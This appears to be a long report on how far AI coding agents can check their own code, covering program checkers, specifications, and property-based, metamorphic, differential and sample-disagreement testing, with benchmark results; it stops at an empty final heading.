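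This is enough to check some yes-or-no answers that the checker couldn't have found. A research summary on Grantome, a database of grants, gives the example of deciding whether two graphs are the same apart from their labels. The graphs could be two railway maps with the station names removed. If the program answers that the maps show the same network, it can supply a matching between the stations, which is easy to check. If it answers that they show different networks, there is no obvious proof for it to supply. The checker instead tosses a coin to pick one of the maps, shuffles the positions of its stations, and runs the program to compare the shuffled map with map 1. If the maps do differ, a correct program will return "same" whenever the coin picked map 1 and "different" whenever it picked map 2. But if the maps show the same network, nothing in the shuffled copy reveals which map it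 came from. The program's answer then matches the coin only half the time, and its chance of passing 20 rounds is about one in a million.

Kompella and Adleman's own checker is for modular exponentiation, which finds the remainder when aᵇ is divided by m. Several encryption systems depend on this calculation. The checker uses the rule aᵇ · aᶠ = aᵇ⁺ᶠ. Suppose the program returns 4 for 3⁵ modulo 7, where the right answer is 5. The checker picks f = 2 and runs the program for 3² and 3⁷, getting 2 and 3. The product 4 × 2 leaves a remainder of 1, not 3, so at least one of the three answers is wrong. The rule alone isn't enough, because a program that always returns 1 satisfies it. Kompella and Adleman therefore also test simple cases, such as a¹ = a, and build up from small exponents to large ones.

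The number of multiplications grows with log log b for the check, where b is the exponent, and with log b for the fastest known direct method. For an exponent with 2,048 binary digits, these logarithms are 11 and 2,048. But the checker repeats each stage many times to reach high confidence, so it saves work only for very long exponents.

These checkers do avoid the refund argument, but only where someone knows a law that links the answer on one input to the answers on others. The rule for adding exponents is such a law, and a refund policy has nothing like it. Even where such a law exists, someone must find a way to use it. Another project summary on Grantome promotes program checking on the grounds that designing a checker is "only as difficult as designing an algorithm" for the problem. If so, a model that struggles to write the algorithm is likely to struggle to design the checker too,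 which is close to this report's central argument.

### One output, or every input

With a certificate or a program checker, a computer checks one output at a time. That may be enough for a finished program, since the computer can run the check on every use. McConnell and colleagues mention a version of the Pentium chip that divided some numbers incorrectly because it had an incomplete table. Multiplying the result by the divisor would expose such an error whenever it occurred, even if nobody had found the gap in the table.

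A failed check shows that the answer is wrong but doesn't supply the right one. The person who asked for the program wanted it to work even on inputs that nobody has tried, and trying every input is rarely possible. A function that takes two 32-bit whole numbers has 2⁶⁴ possible inputs, and testing them all at a billion a second would take about 585 years.

Rice's theorem, from the 1950s, shows that no tool can correctly decide, for every program, whether it is right on every input. The same is true of any other property of what programs compute, as long as some programs have it and others lack it.

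No tool can tell, for every program, whether it splits bills correctly. Suppose one could. Take any program Q, and write a new program that runs Q, ignores the result, and then splits the bill correctly. The new program splits bills correctly only if Q eventually stops, so the tool could also tell whether any program stops. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that this is impossible, and *Why Writing Correct Software Is Hard* derives several limits on software verification from his result. Cousot, Giacobazzi and Ranzato prove a version of Rice's theorem for tools that analyse programs. They also compare finding true statements about a program with checking statements that someone supplies. The two problems are equivalent when the tool has a finite set of possible statements to work with, but finding them is harder when the set is infinite.

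Rice's theorem applies only to a tool that must return the right verdict on every possible program, and a coding agent writes only one. A program without loops or functions that call themselves always stops, and a tool can confirm this by looking for them. A programmer can also choose a form that is easy to check. Many websites let users format comments in Markdown, a simple notation, because it is hard to verify that arbitrary HTML is harmless. A tool may also reject any program it can't decide about, though it will then reject some acceptable ones. The theorem therefore doesn't settle whether a model can check its own code if it writes that code to be easy to check.

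### Can a layperson check a website?

Wei is more optimistic about checking than Wentworth. Wei's "verifier's law" holds that the ease of training AI to do a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. It depends on five conditions:

- Everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
- Someone or something can check a solution in seconds.
- Many solutions can be checked at once.
- The result of the check closely follows the real quality of the solution.
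- The check can rank solutions as well as accept or reject them.

As an example of easy checking, Wei says that a team of engineers needs years to write a site like Instagram, but any layperson can quickly verify that it works. They can upload a picture and see whether it appears. If it doesn't, they have found a fault in a minute without knowing any programming.

A visitor who takes a quick look and finds nothing wrong learns much less than one who finds a fault. The visitor can't tell whether a deleted photo is gone from the company's computers, whether a stranger with the right link can open a private one, or whether the site will still work when a million people use it at once. The "like" count may go wrong only when two users press the button at the same instant. People might also disagree about which pictures should come first. The quick look meets Wei's condition on speed, but it falls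 well short on how closely the check tracks real quality. It is a partial oracle, good at catching visible faults. The engineers spent many of those years on things that a visitor never sees.

Wei's law applies only to tasks that meet its conditions, so a bad example doesn't refute it. But the example shows how easily someone can judge a task verifiable by looking only at the part on the screen.

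### Wentworth and Christiano

Wentworth's main example of a problem that is harder to check than to solve is writing a program that stops. Writing one is trivial, but no procedure can decide for every program whether it stops.

Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, replied that this compares an easy case of writing with the hardest cases of checking. Anyone can make a pile of sand more than six inches tall by making it twelve inches tall. It is very hard to confirm that a pile of 6.0000001 inches is tall enough, but the customer can ask for a taller one. Likewise, someone who wants a program that stops can reject any program that doesn't obviously stop. Christiano granted that verifying that arbitrary software is secure is much harder than writing secure software, but argued that people can still delegate a lot of useful work.

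This answers the example from Turing, and it is good practice in code review. It works when the reviewer notices that something is unclear. A commenter on Wentworth's *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024) distinguishes outputs that leave a reviewer unsure from outputs that the reviewer confidently but wrongly accepts. The commenter considers only the confident mistakes risky and expects them to be rare with a good reviewer. They might not be rare with the bill splitter. Code that returns `[334, 333, 333]` is short and clear, so nobody would send it back unless they knew that the payer should absorb the odd cent.

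Christiano also argues that it is very hard to tell whether a program has a security hole, but easy to confirm a correct report of one, if necessary by carrying out the attack. Jan Leike, in *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, similarly proposes having another model point out possible bugs in code written by a language model. A person then judges each report, which is easier than finding the bug.

One participant in the debate objected that this leads to a loop in which the AI reports a problem, someone fixes it, and the AI looks again. People want to reach the point where they can trust a report that the code does exactly what they asked, and confirming one bug doesn't show that there are no others. An input on which a program fails is a certificate that it has a bug, but the claim that it has no bugs covers every input, and usually nothing so short will prove it. If a program has 20 bugs and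 a reviewing model has a 90% chance of finding each, independently of the rest, it finds all 20 only about 12% of the time, so at least one bug usually remains even if people can confirm every bug it reports.

Wentworth added that people wouldn't normally notice when checking had failed, so having seen few such cases is weak evidence that they are rare. Christiano suggested looking for bugs that take an hour, or a hundred hours, to recognise after someone points them out. In a contest for C programs with hidden malicious behaviour, Christiano found the tricks fairly easy for a layperson to recognise once explained. This supports the claim about confirming bugs, but it is little evidence of how many would have gone unreported, because the judges knew that every entry contained a trick.

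A commenter on Wentworth's 2024 post imagines outsourcing part of an app and receiving a large amount of C code. The commenter doubts they could verify that it does what they want and has no security holes, partly because stating the requirement formally can take as much work as writing the code. A critic objected that Wentworth attacks the claim that checking is easy, when the claim at issue is that checking is easier than doing the work. The distinction is a good one, but an agent that must decide tonight whether it is finished cannot use a check that takes a week, even if the programming took a year.

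Another reader of the post gives an example from programming. If a colleague takes over halfway through a piece of work and writes the next step, the reader gets lost and would rather have done it alone. The reader can review and approve a finished piece from the colleague much faster than they could have built it. But if that piece is one feature of a larger project, the reader often can't tell whether it was the right feature to build without knowing the full plan.

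## Why writing down what counts as success is much of the work

Checking that a list is sorted is easy because everyone already agrees on what "sorted" means. But most requests to a programmer start with something a person wants to happen in a shop or an office. Someone has to turn that into rules for a computer, and both the program and its check depend on those rules.

### From a wish to a specification

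*Deriving Specifications from Requirements* (Jackson and Zave, 1995) works through this step for a coin-operated turnstile at a zoo. The zoo wants nobody to enter without paying and anyone who has paid to be able to enter. A small computer receives a signal when a visitor inserts a valid coin or pushes the barrier, and it can lock or unlock the barrier.

The turnstile's computer can't sense anyone entering or make anyone insert a coin, so "nobody enters without paying" is no use as an instruction to it. Jackson and Zave therefore look for facts about the turnstile that hold whatever the computer does. A visitor must push the barrier before entering, and nobody can push it while it is locked. Hydraulic damping slows the barrier, so at least 750 milliseconds pass between a push and the visitor's entry, and at least another 10 milliseconds pass before the next push.

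From these facts they derive rules that the computer can follow. It must keep the barrier locked unless there have been more coins than pushes. When a visitor inserts a coin while the barrier is locked, the computer must unlock it within 250 milliseconds. After a push that uses up the last coin, the computer must lock the barrier again within 760 milliseconds.

Let R be the requirement, W the assumptions about the world, S the specification and P the program. In the notation that Sion and April base on Zave and Jackson's work, a correct development satisfies

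S ∧ W ⊨ R and P ⊨ S.

The specification and the assumptions together must guarantee the requirement, and the program must satisfy the specification. "Four dark corners of requirements engineering", a 1997 paper by Zave and Jackson, gives a fuller account.

The 760-millisecond rule no longer refers to visitors or payment. A programmer who reads only that rule can't tell what it is for, or that it depends on the damping. If the damper wears out and visitors can follow each other within half a second, the program will still satisfy every rule and pass every test, but some people will get in free.

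The rules also depend on cases that someone has to think to ask about. Jackson and Zave's zoo lets a teacher pay for a whole class before anyone goes in, so the program must work even when coins and pushes don't alternate. A programmer who pictured only single visitors might well have assumed that they always alternate.

Easterbrook (2004), in *What are requirements?*, describes a similar case, a program that opens a door when someone enters a valid password. In an office where staff keep their passwords secret, the program keeps strangers out. In a care home where residents share their passwords because they can't remember them, the same program still meets its specification but lets in the wrong people.

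### What tests can and can't close

Sion and April use this scheme to name four gaps between what people want and what a program does in use. The zoo examples here are illustrations.

| Gap | Lies between | At the zoo | Proposed remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requirement | What people need and the specification | The written rules leave out the teacher with a class | A person approves a list of what the program must demonstrate |
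| Conformance | The specification and the program | The program takes 900 milliseconds to lock the barrier | Tests and other verification |
| Evaluation | The tests that the agent can see and the specification | Every visible test has one visitor, and the program fails with two | Keep the deciding tests hidden from the agent |
| Model | The assumptions about the world and actual use | The damper wears out | Incidents in use lead people to revise the assumptions |

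Testing against the specification can close only the conformance gap, and a finite test suite usually narrows that gap without closing it. Sion and April measure the evaluation gap as the probability that a program passes the visible tests minus the probability that it passes the hidden ones. If an agent's programs pass the visible tests on 95% of tasks and the hidden tests on 80%, the gap is 15 percentage points.

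Hidden tests don't help with requirements missing from the specification, because their author works from the same specification. If the specification leaves out the teacher, the hidden tests probably will too. Even if writing a test reveals that a rule is missing, someone still has to ask the zoo what the rule should be.

### One payment, sent twice

One of Sion and April's example requirements is "Retrying a payment never creates a second transaction". It is short, and most people would agree with it immediately.

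Suppose a customer presses a button to pay, and the phone loses its connection before a reply arrives. The app can't detect whether the request got lost or the server charged the card and the reply got lost. If the app doesn't resend the request, the shop may go unpaid, and if it does, the customer may pay twice. Amazon's cloud division explains in *REL04-BP04 Make mutating operations idempotent* that it is fairly simple to do something at most once, by sending one request, or at least once, by repeating the request until a confirmation arrives, but harder to do it exactly once.

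The usual remedy is an *idempotency key*, a unique label that the app attaches to the payment and sends again with every retry. The server remembers the key and doesn't charge a second time. An obvious test looks like this:

```
pay(key="A1", amount=5000)
pay(key="A1", amount=5000)
assert number_of_transactions() == 1
```

Here the first request succeeds and finishes before the second begins, and both come from the same customer, moments apart, for the same amount. Real retries often differ from this, so the author of a better test has several things to decide:

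- What counts as a retry? Two identical payments might be for two coffees, so the server relies on the key. If the app makes a new key each time the customer presses the button, the server will charge twice and still follow its own rules. Stripe's *Advanced error handling*, a guide from the payment company, suggests deriving the key from something like the ID of the shopping cart.
- Does a key belong to a user or to a login session? In one service that Sion and April tested, it belongs to the user. If it belonged to the session, a customer who logged in again after a timeout could pay twice. If it belonged to nobody in particular, one customer who happened to send another's key could receive the other's receipt.
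- How long does the server remember a key? Stripe's older interface keeps keys for at least 24 hours, and its newer one recognises retries for 30 days, according to Stripe's *API v2 overview*. Chargebee, a billing company, allows 30 minutes. The word "never" has become a number, and someone who retries Friday's payment on Monday may pay twice under one rule and not under another.
- What if the key is the same but the amount is different? Stripe's *Idempotent requests* specifies an error for this case. A server that looked only at the key might return the old receipt for 50 dollars when the customer now owes 60.
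- What if the first attempt failed? Stripe's older interface returns the saved response, even if it was a server error, while the newer one tries the failed work again. The payment company Checkout.com, in *Idempotency* (2025), likewise saves nothing from a failed request and reattempts the payment.
- What if two copies arrive together? Two servers may each look up the key, find nothing and charge the card. To prevent this, the system has to record the key before charging, in a way that only one request can succeed. Stripe and Checkout.com process one request and return a conflict error for the other.
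- When should the app stop trying? Stripe advises stopping after 24 hours and finding out what happened, if necessary by contacting its support staff. Part of the guarantee then depends on a person.

These choices change which programs a test accepts. A test that requires the saved error after a failed attempt would accept Stripe's older interface but reject the newer one, which makes a fresh attempt. The three-line test above can't detect the problem with simultaneous requests because it always waits for the first request to finish. In a sample report for this requirement, Sion and April list simultaneous retries across several servers as unverified because the test environment doesn't model them.

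*The Idempotency-Key HTTP Header Field* (Jena and Dalal, 2025), a proposed web standard, settles only part of this. It recommends particular error codes for a changed payload and for a retry that arrives too early. But it leaves each service to define what makes a key unique, when a key expires and how to compare two requests, and requires the service to publish its rules.

A language model that has read the documentation knows the options, but it can't tell from the requirement which of them this shop wants. For a small shop, most of these choices are routine, and an agent that copied Stripe's rules and listed them for the owner would probably do well. A shop that uses Stripe directly can take many expected answers from Stripe's documentation, so Stripe's engineers have already done much of the work of writing down what counts as success.

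### Is a detailed specification just code?

If one sentence about payments needs this many decisions, writing them all down might take as much work as writing the program. The programmer Gabriella Gonzalez argues this in *A sufficiently detailed spec is code* (2026), a post on the blog Haskell for all that criticises spec-driven development. In *Understanding Spec-Driven-Development*, Böckeler (2025) describes the practice as writing a specification before having AI write the code, but says the definition is still in flux.

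Gonzalez's main example is Symphony, an OpenAI program that assigns work to coding agents. OpenAI published a specification for it and invited readers to have their own agent build it in any programming language. Gonzalez found that much of the specification was effectively code. It lists database fields with their types, gives a startup routine in pseudocode, and includes a formula that can be copied into the program as a line of code. The formula sets the wait before retrying a failed task at 10 seconds × 2ⁿ⁻¹ for attempt n, up to a default limit of five minutes.

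Symphony's specification was a sixth as long as the implementation that came with it, which was written in the programming language Elixir. When Gonzalez asked Claude Code to build Symphony in Haskell, the resulting program had several bugs. Even when it ran without error messages, it made no progress on a sample task of creating an empty code repository. Gonzalez concludes that a document precise enough to reliably produce a working program has to turn into code or something close to it.

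This was one attempt, in March 2026, and agents have improved since. The post also doesn't separate bugs caused by gaps in the document from bugs where the agent got a clear instruction wrong. Only the first kind would show that the specification needed more detail. The document's length can support either side of the argument, because a document that settled every important decision in a sixth of the space would save a lot of writing. Gonzalez answers that this one evidently didn't settle them.

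Gonzalez also points to YAML, a format that many programs use for their settings. Its specification is extremely detailed and comes with a test suite, yet most programs that read YAML don't fully conform to it. This is good evidence that a detailed specification doesn't guarantee a correct program, but weaker evidence that a specification has to be code. People can still compare a program with the YAML specification to find where the program is wrong.

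For some tasks the specification is clearly much shorter than the code. Suppose a program divides one whole number n by another, d, and returns a quotient q and a remainder r. For positive d, its whole specification is

n = q · d + r, with 0 ≤ r < d.

Only one pair of whole numbers q and r satisfies this specification. A fast program for numbers with thousands of digits may need hundreds of lines, but the specification stays the same length because it includes none of the methods that make the program fast. The payment server is different because much of its code consists of rules that someone had to choose.

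A commenter in a Hacker News discussion of the post says that in everyday code, someone who asks for the object in a list doesn't have to write out the loop that finds it, because that part is obvious. Rickard narrows the objection further in *The Spec Layer*, saying it applies most strongly when people edit the specification instead of the code, as the company Tessl is exploring. With other tools, people still edit the code, and the specification records the requirements and design for one change, or the decisions behind it. Brooker (2026), in *Spec Driven Development isn’t Waterfall*, sums up the practice as "Write down what you mean" and rejects the comparison with the older method of fixing all requirements before programming starts.

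An essay published by O'Reilly makes a more detailed case for specifications. A vague request takes little effort to write, but someone then has to review each result and decide whether it matches the goal, and that person becomes the oracle. When people wrote all the code, the work was slow enough for a colleague to notice a missing case. An agent can turn a vague idea into a plausible system before anyone has agreed on what the system should do. The essay acknowledges that a specification needs its own review, because it may describe the normal case and leave out retries and partial failures. It recommends more detail for predictable work, such as moving data between systems, and less for exploratory work.

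This position is sensible and compatible with much of Gonzalez's, since Gonzalez also thinks that good specifications take hard thought and doubts that people in a hurry will do it. The essay offers no measurements. In Sion and April's experiment, agents that wrote tests from a specification before seeing any code raised at least one open question in 91.1% of runs, which is a small piece of evidence that the exercise reveals decisions that need to be made.

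### Specifications written by models

*CodeSpecBench* (Chen, Dai and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can write specifications that a computer can run. Each specification has a *precondition*, which checks the input, and a *postcondition*, which checks the result.

In one example, a function receives a list of numbers and a target, and must return the positions of two different elements that add up to the target. For the list `[3, 2, 4]` and the target 6, the answer is `[1, 2]`, counting from zero. The postcondition checks that the positions are different, that both are in the list and that the numbers at those positions add up to the target. Every valid input has exactly one such pair, so the precondition goes through all the pairs, keeps those that add up to the target and checks that there is only one. That pair is the answer, so the precondition contains a slow but complete solution.

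The benchmark has 2,494 self-contained problems of this kind from the practice site LeetCode, and 500 reported issues from real Python projects. For most of the LeetCode problems, the researchers collected about 50 valid inputs with correct outputs from the site's own judge, and 50 inputs that the judge rejected. They also had three models attempt each problem and kept the wrong outputs, about 68 per problem on average. For the issues, they attached each specification to the affected functions and ran the project's tests on the fixed code and on the buggy code. A specification passed if it accepted every correct case and rejected every wrong one. These are the results for four of the 15 models, as percentages of tasks:

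| Model | LeetCode: accepts all correct | LeetCode: rejects all wrong | LeetCode: both | Projects: accepts all correct | Projects: rejects all wrong | Projects: both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 82.0 | 59.7 | 47.0 | 19.6 | 45.8 | 9.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88.1 | 52.8 | 46.2 | 30.8 | 53.0 | 18.2 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 85.0 | 46.0 | 40.5 | 37.4 | 57.2 | 20.2 |
| GPT-5 | 75.1 | 52.4 | 40.2 | 18.8 | 58.6 | 8.6 |

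GPT-5-mini had the best overall score on the LeetCode problems, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet had the best on the projects. The LeetCode specifications were usually too loose and allowed wrong results or illegal inputs. The project specifications more often rejected correct behaviour, and many misused other parts of the project or required one particular implementation. A check that crashes every time also rejects every bug, so broken checks probably explain some of the higher scores for rejecting wrong behaviour on the projects.

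Chen and colleagues conclude that writing a specification is much harder for models than writing the solution. Claude 4.5 Sonnet scored 21.0% on writing specifications for the projects in this comparison and 77.2% on writing solutions. But the solution figure comes from the model developer's report, so the conditions may have differed.

The researchers also compared the two tasks on LeetCode, where Qwen3-32B scored 13.1% on specifications and 71.2% on solutions. Specifications had to reject illegal inputs, while solutions received only legal ones. The researchers classified the errors of two models, and mistakes about the type or range of values made up 48% and 54% of the failures. Much of the difference may therefore come from having to state which inputs are legal, which a programmer can often leave out. Lim, Hahn and colleagues point out in *ContractEval* that task descriptions often leave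 it out too.

All 15 models date from 2025 or earlier, so the best current models would probably score higher. But loose checks were still a problem in mid-2026. *Teaching Code LLMs to Reason with Intermediate Formal Specifications* (Le-Anh, Le and Nguyen, 2026) reports that code models often wrote checks that were invalid, trivial or too weak to catch a fault that changed the program's behaviour.

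In one experiment, model-written specifications helped pick correct programs even though most of the specifications were wrong somewhere, because they still ruled out enough bad results. Chen and colleagues had Qwen3-32B write ten programs for each LeetCode problem, along with a specification and five test inputs. They discarded inputs that failed the precondition, ran the programs on the rest and ranked them by how often their results met the postcondition. The top-ranked program was correct 73.9% of the time, compared with 71.2% for one picked at random. For the smaller Qwen3-8B, the figures were 62.2% and 59.4%.

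## Checks that work without knowing the answer

Those faulty specifications were still useful as partial oracles. Software testers have developed several techniques for checking programs whose correct output nobody knows in advance. A coding agent can use all of them, but for each one, someone has to supply a standard for judging the output.

### Property-based testing

In property-based testing, someone states a rule that every correct output must obey, and a computer searches for an input that breaks it. Naziri, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *A Multi-Domain Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs at Writing Property-Based Tests*, divide such a test into a generator, which draws inputs, and an oracle, which checks the rule on each one. For a program f and a property P, the test tries to find out whether

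∀x ∈ X: pre(x) ⇒ P(x, f(x)),

which means that P holds for every input x that meets the precondition. The test checks this on a sample of inputs.

For the bill splitter, a test of this kind could look as follows in Hypothesis, a Python library for property-based testing:

```python
@given(st.integers(0, 100_000), st.integers(1, 20))
def test_split(total, people):
    shares = split(total, people)
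    assert len(shares) == people
    assert sum(shares) == total
    assert max(shares) - min(shares) <= 1
```

By default, Hypothesis tries 100 inputs. If the function loses leftover cents, most bills will break the rule about the sum. The library then looks for a smaller input that still fails. It might report a bill of 1 cent for two people, which is easier to debug than a bill of 73,418 cents for 17 people.

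Writing this test doesn't require working out any of the shares. But the test accepts any rule for assigning the odd cent, and its generator produces no bills above 1,000 dollars. If the function fails on one bill in 10,000, a run of 100 random inputs has only about a 1% chance of including such a bill.

Language models were not very good at writing properties at first. According to the survey *Adaptive and AI-Augmented Security Testing* (2026), Vikram and colleagues found that models often wrote properties that were false or trivial, such as that a function returns a value of the correct type. An agent can do better because it can read the surrounding code, run its tests and revise them. In *Agentic Property-Based Testing* (2025), Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues tested 100 Python packages with an agent built on Claude Opus 4.1, which filed 984 bug reports. The researchers reviewed 50 reports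 from the 80% that a model had ranked highest and judged 56% of them to be real bugs.

One of the real bugs was in NumPy, a widely used library for numerical work. A function that draws random numbers from the Wald distribution sometimes returned negative numbers, which it should never do. The agent didn't need to know which number the function should have drawn to catch this, and the maintainers accepted a fix.

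The agent also checked that Easter falls on a Sunday, a property that seemed just as safe. It found that for some years a date library's Julian calendar Easter fell on other weekdays. The maintainers replied that this was intended and came from the difference between calendar systems, but agreed it was confusing. Maaz and colleagues acknowledge that their agent can't tell a bug from an unusual design choice.

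Naziri and colleagues later used the same agent, with newer models, on ten large programs, including databases and compilers. They filed 180 bug reports, of which 44 duplicated reports that other people had made after the models' training data ended. Maintainers have confirmed 65 of the other 136, rejected three, and not yet replied to the rest. This is strong evidence that models can now write useful checks for code they didn't write.

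The programs' own documentation stated the property behind 78% of these tests, so the maintainers of PostgreSQL and the other programs had already written down much of what counts as correct. An agent testing a payment app it has just written has no such documentation, except any it wrote itself.

### Metamorphic testing

Metamorphic testing compares several runs of the same program. The tester starts with an input whose answer nobody knows, changes it in a way that should affect the answer predictably, and checks whether the two outputs are related as predicted. *Metamorphic Testing* (Chen, Cheung and Yiu, 1998) introduced the method partly because of Weyuker's point that testers often lack an oracle. One of its examples is a program that finds the shortest route between two points on a map. It is hard to confirm that a route is the shortest, but on a map without one-way streets, the shortest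 route back must have the same length.

*Metamorphic Testing and Beyond* (Chen, Kuo and colleagues, 2004) uses the relation sin x = sin(180° − x). Suppose a program returns 0.8415 for 57.3°, which a tester can't easily verify by hand. The tester runs it again on 122.7° and gets 0.8402. The two results should be equal, so at least one is wrong.

In another example, a faulty sine program gave correct results at 0°, 30°, 45°, 60° and 90°. But when ten relations were checked at each angle, at least two exposed the fault every time, and seven did at 90°. One relation exposed it at all five angles and two never did, so it is better to use several.

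A program can satisfy all ten relations and still be wrong, though. For the single relation above, a program that always returns 0 is enough. A program that computes sin 25x instead of sin x does much better. Its output for 180° − x is

sin(25 × 180° − 25x) = sin(4,500° − 25x) = sin(180° − 25x) = sin 25x,

because 4,500° is twelve full turns plus 180°. It also satisfies the other nine relations and is right at all five familiar angles. For example, at 30° it computes the sine of 750°, which is two full turns plus 30°. But at 42° it returns −0.5, where the right answer is 0.6691. Nobody would write this program by accident, and a tester who knows only that the sine is positive between 0° and 180° would catch it at 42°. Still, it shows that ten true relations and five known answers don't determine the function.

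The bill splitter has a simple relation too. If the bill grows by one cent per person, each share should grow by one cent. A function that charges everything to the first person breaks this relation, since it turns `[1000, 0, 0]` into `[1003, 0, 0]` instead of `[1001, 1, 1]`. A function that loses the leftover cent still satisfies it, because `[333, 333, 333]` becomes `[334, 334, 334]`. Checking the sum of the shares catches the lost cent but misses the unfair split.

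Finding relations takes knowledge of the subject, and choosing good ones may also take some knowledge of the program. Chen and colleagues tested several relations on 21 deliberately broken versions of a shortest-route program. Swapping the start and the destination exposed the most faults, even though it was the simplest relation they tried. They explain that the search then runs in the opposite direction, so a fault is less likely to affect both runs equally. Relations that only renumbered the points on the map changed the search little and exposed fewer faults.

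### Differential testing

Differential testing runs two programs on the same inputs and compares their outputs. The second program serves as a pseudo-oracle. It can be an earlier version of the first, another product, or a slow version simple enough that people trust it.

The method suits an agent whose task is to make existing code faster, because the old code defines the right answer. In *Agentic Code Optimization via Compiler-LLM Cooperation*, Mikek, Vashchilenko and colleagues (2026) had Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite programs from coding competitions. A testing agent wrote a script that generated 15 inputs, and the system compared each rewrite's output with the original's. Only 51% of the rewrites passed. The comparison can't catch a rewrite that goes wrong only on other inputs, and it counts any bug in the original as correct.

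The most impressive case is a compiler, a program that translates source code into processor instructions. In February 2026 the Anthropic researcher Nicholas Carlini had 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 work in parallel on a new C compiler. Carlini reports in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* that this took two weeks, nearly 2,000 sessions and just under $20,000. The agents produced 100,000 lines of code that could compile Linux 6.9 for three families of processor, though an existing compiler had to handle a step of the startup code for one of them. The new compiler also passed 99% of the tests in most standard test suites.

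Carlini put most of his own effort into the tests and the environment around the agents, and writes that the verifier has to be "nearly perfect" or Claude will solve the wrong problem. On the standard test suites, each agent could work on a different failing test. But compiling the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, was one enormous task, so all 16 agents ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote each other's work.

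Carlini got the agents making progress again by using GCC, a C compiler that programmers have used for decades. A new script compiled most of the kernel's files, chosen at random, with GCC and the rest with Claude's compiler. If the kernel worked, Claude's compiler had handled its files correctly. If the kernel failed, the script recompiled some of those files with GCC and tried again. If one file among 1,024 were badly compiled, for example, halving the number of possible files each time would find it in ten attempts. Each agent could then fix a different bug in a different file. Some files failed only when paired with another, and finding those pairs required a further technique.

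The test was whether the kernel worked, and when it didn't, GCC made it possible to locate the fault. GCC's output wasn't the expected answer, since two correct compilers can produce quite different instructions.

A more usual comparison came soon afterwards, when two compiler-testing tools from computer scientist Regehr's group were run on Claude's compiler (Regehr, 2026). Both tools generate random C programs. With Csmith, the tester compiles each program with two compilers and compares the printed results, while YARPGen predicts the correct output itself. Claude's compiler silently mistranslated 14 of 101 programs from Csmith and 5 of 101 from YARPGen, although it had scored 99% on the standard suites.

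Regehr had OpenAI's Codex fix the bugs one at a time, giving it only short failing programs and good compilers to compare with. After 11 fixes, about 200,000 new programs from each tool exposed no more mistranslations. Regehr was impressed by the fixes but expects more bugs in the parts of C that the two tools don't generate.

Good inputs for such a comparison can take a lot of work to produce. Italiano notes that Csmith, which generates random C programs to test compilers, contains well over 40,000 lines of handwritten code. The reference can also be wrong. Yang, Chen and colleagues used Csmith to find more than 325 previously unknown compiler bugs (*Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, 2011). Every compiler they tested silently produced wrong code for some valid program.

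Few programming tasks come with anything like GCC. C has a published standard, several mature compilers, large test suites and a huge amount of working code to try. The agents were writing a program whose behaviour other people had settled over decades. Most people who ask for new software want something that doesn't exist yet, or a version of something that follows their own rules.

A product that does nearly the same thing is a poor reference where the two should differ. Monese and Splitwise, for example, use different rules for the odd cent. Testing a new bill splitter against either app would raise false alarms on uneven bills unless the new app was meant to follow the same rule. The comparison could still confirm that each app's shares add up to the bill, but a one-line property test does that too.

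### Disagreement among samples

When there is no other program to compare against, a model can write several. *Incoherence as Oracle-less Measure of Error in LLM-Based Code Generation* (Valentin, Madadi and colleagues, AAAI 2026) shows how much a user can conclude from the differences between them.

Let e be the probability that a program sampled from the model gives a wrong output on a randomly chosen input. Let d be the probability that two independently sampled programs give different outputs on such an input. If there is only one right answer and both programs are right, their outputs must be equal. So whenever the outputs differ, the first program is wrong, or the second is, or both are. The probability that at least one of two things happens is never more than the sum of their probabilities, which gives

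d ≤ e + e, and therefore e ≥ d/2.

If two programs sampled from the model disagree on 30% of inputs, they must be wrong on at least 15% of inputs on average. This can be calculated without knowing any of the right answers.

The bound works in one direction only. Here are four ways in which a model's programs might behave on one input:

| Outputs on the input | Error rate | Disagreement | Lowest possible error rate by the bound |
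|---|---|---|---|
| 80% right, the rest wrong in different ways | 20% | 36% | 18% |
| 80% right, the rest wrong in the same way | 20% | 32% | 16% |
| 20% right, the rest wrong in the same way | 80% | 32% | 16% |
| All wrong in the same way | 100% | 0% | 0% |

The second and third models' outputs disagree equally often, although one model is usually right and the other usually wrong. Picking the most common output would therefore give the right answer for only one of them. In the last row, the model makes the same mistake every time, so the method doesn't detect it.

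Valentin and colleagues tested the idea on 16 models from 2025 and earlier, using two collections of short Python tasks, HumanEval and MBPP. Each model wrote ten programs per task, and the researchers ran them on 1,000 generated inputs. Among the tasks where at least some outputs were wrong, the method detected a problem without a reference solution in 69% of the MBPP tasks and 66% of the HumanEval tasks, because the programs disagreed on at least one input.

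On MBPP tasks where the ten programs never disagreed, their outputs were still wrong 19% of the time, compared with 30% over all tasks. On HumanEval the figures were 5% and 11%. Agreement is therefore some evidence that a program is right, but it was fairly weak on MBPP. Some of these errors may come from the benchmark, since task descriptions can be ambiguous and reference solutions can be wrong.

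In the paper's extended version (2025), disagreement revealed 92% of the faulty cases on HumanEval for the small model LLaMA 3 8B but only 30% for Claude 4 Opus. On MBPP, Claude 4 Opus's programs gave wrong outputs 27% of the time but disagreed only 5.8% of the time, so the bound could prove only that the error rate was at least 2.9%. Capable models don't always repeat their mistakes this consistently, and disagreement revealed about 70% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's faulty cases on both collections. But a model can make fewer mistakes and still become harder to check this way, because it makes the remaining ones more consistently.

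Generating more programs, or more varied ones, reveals more faults. With GPT-4o on MBPP, ten programs per task revealed 72% of the faulty cases and 50 revealed 81%. Raising the temperature, which makes the model's choice of words more random, had a larger effect. The share rose from 54% at a temperature of 0.2 to 81% at 1. Neither change helps if every program is based on the same misreading of the request.

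The method is guaranteed to raise no false alarms only if each input has one right answer. For "split the bill evenly", one program may return `[334, 333, 333]` and another `[333, 334, 333]`, and both follow the instruction. An agent could still use this disagreement by asking the owner who should pay the extra cent, but it would have no reason to ask if all ten programs charged that cent to the first person.

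### Trusting the program that disagrees

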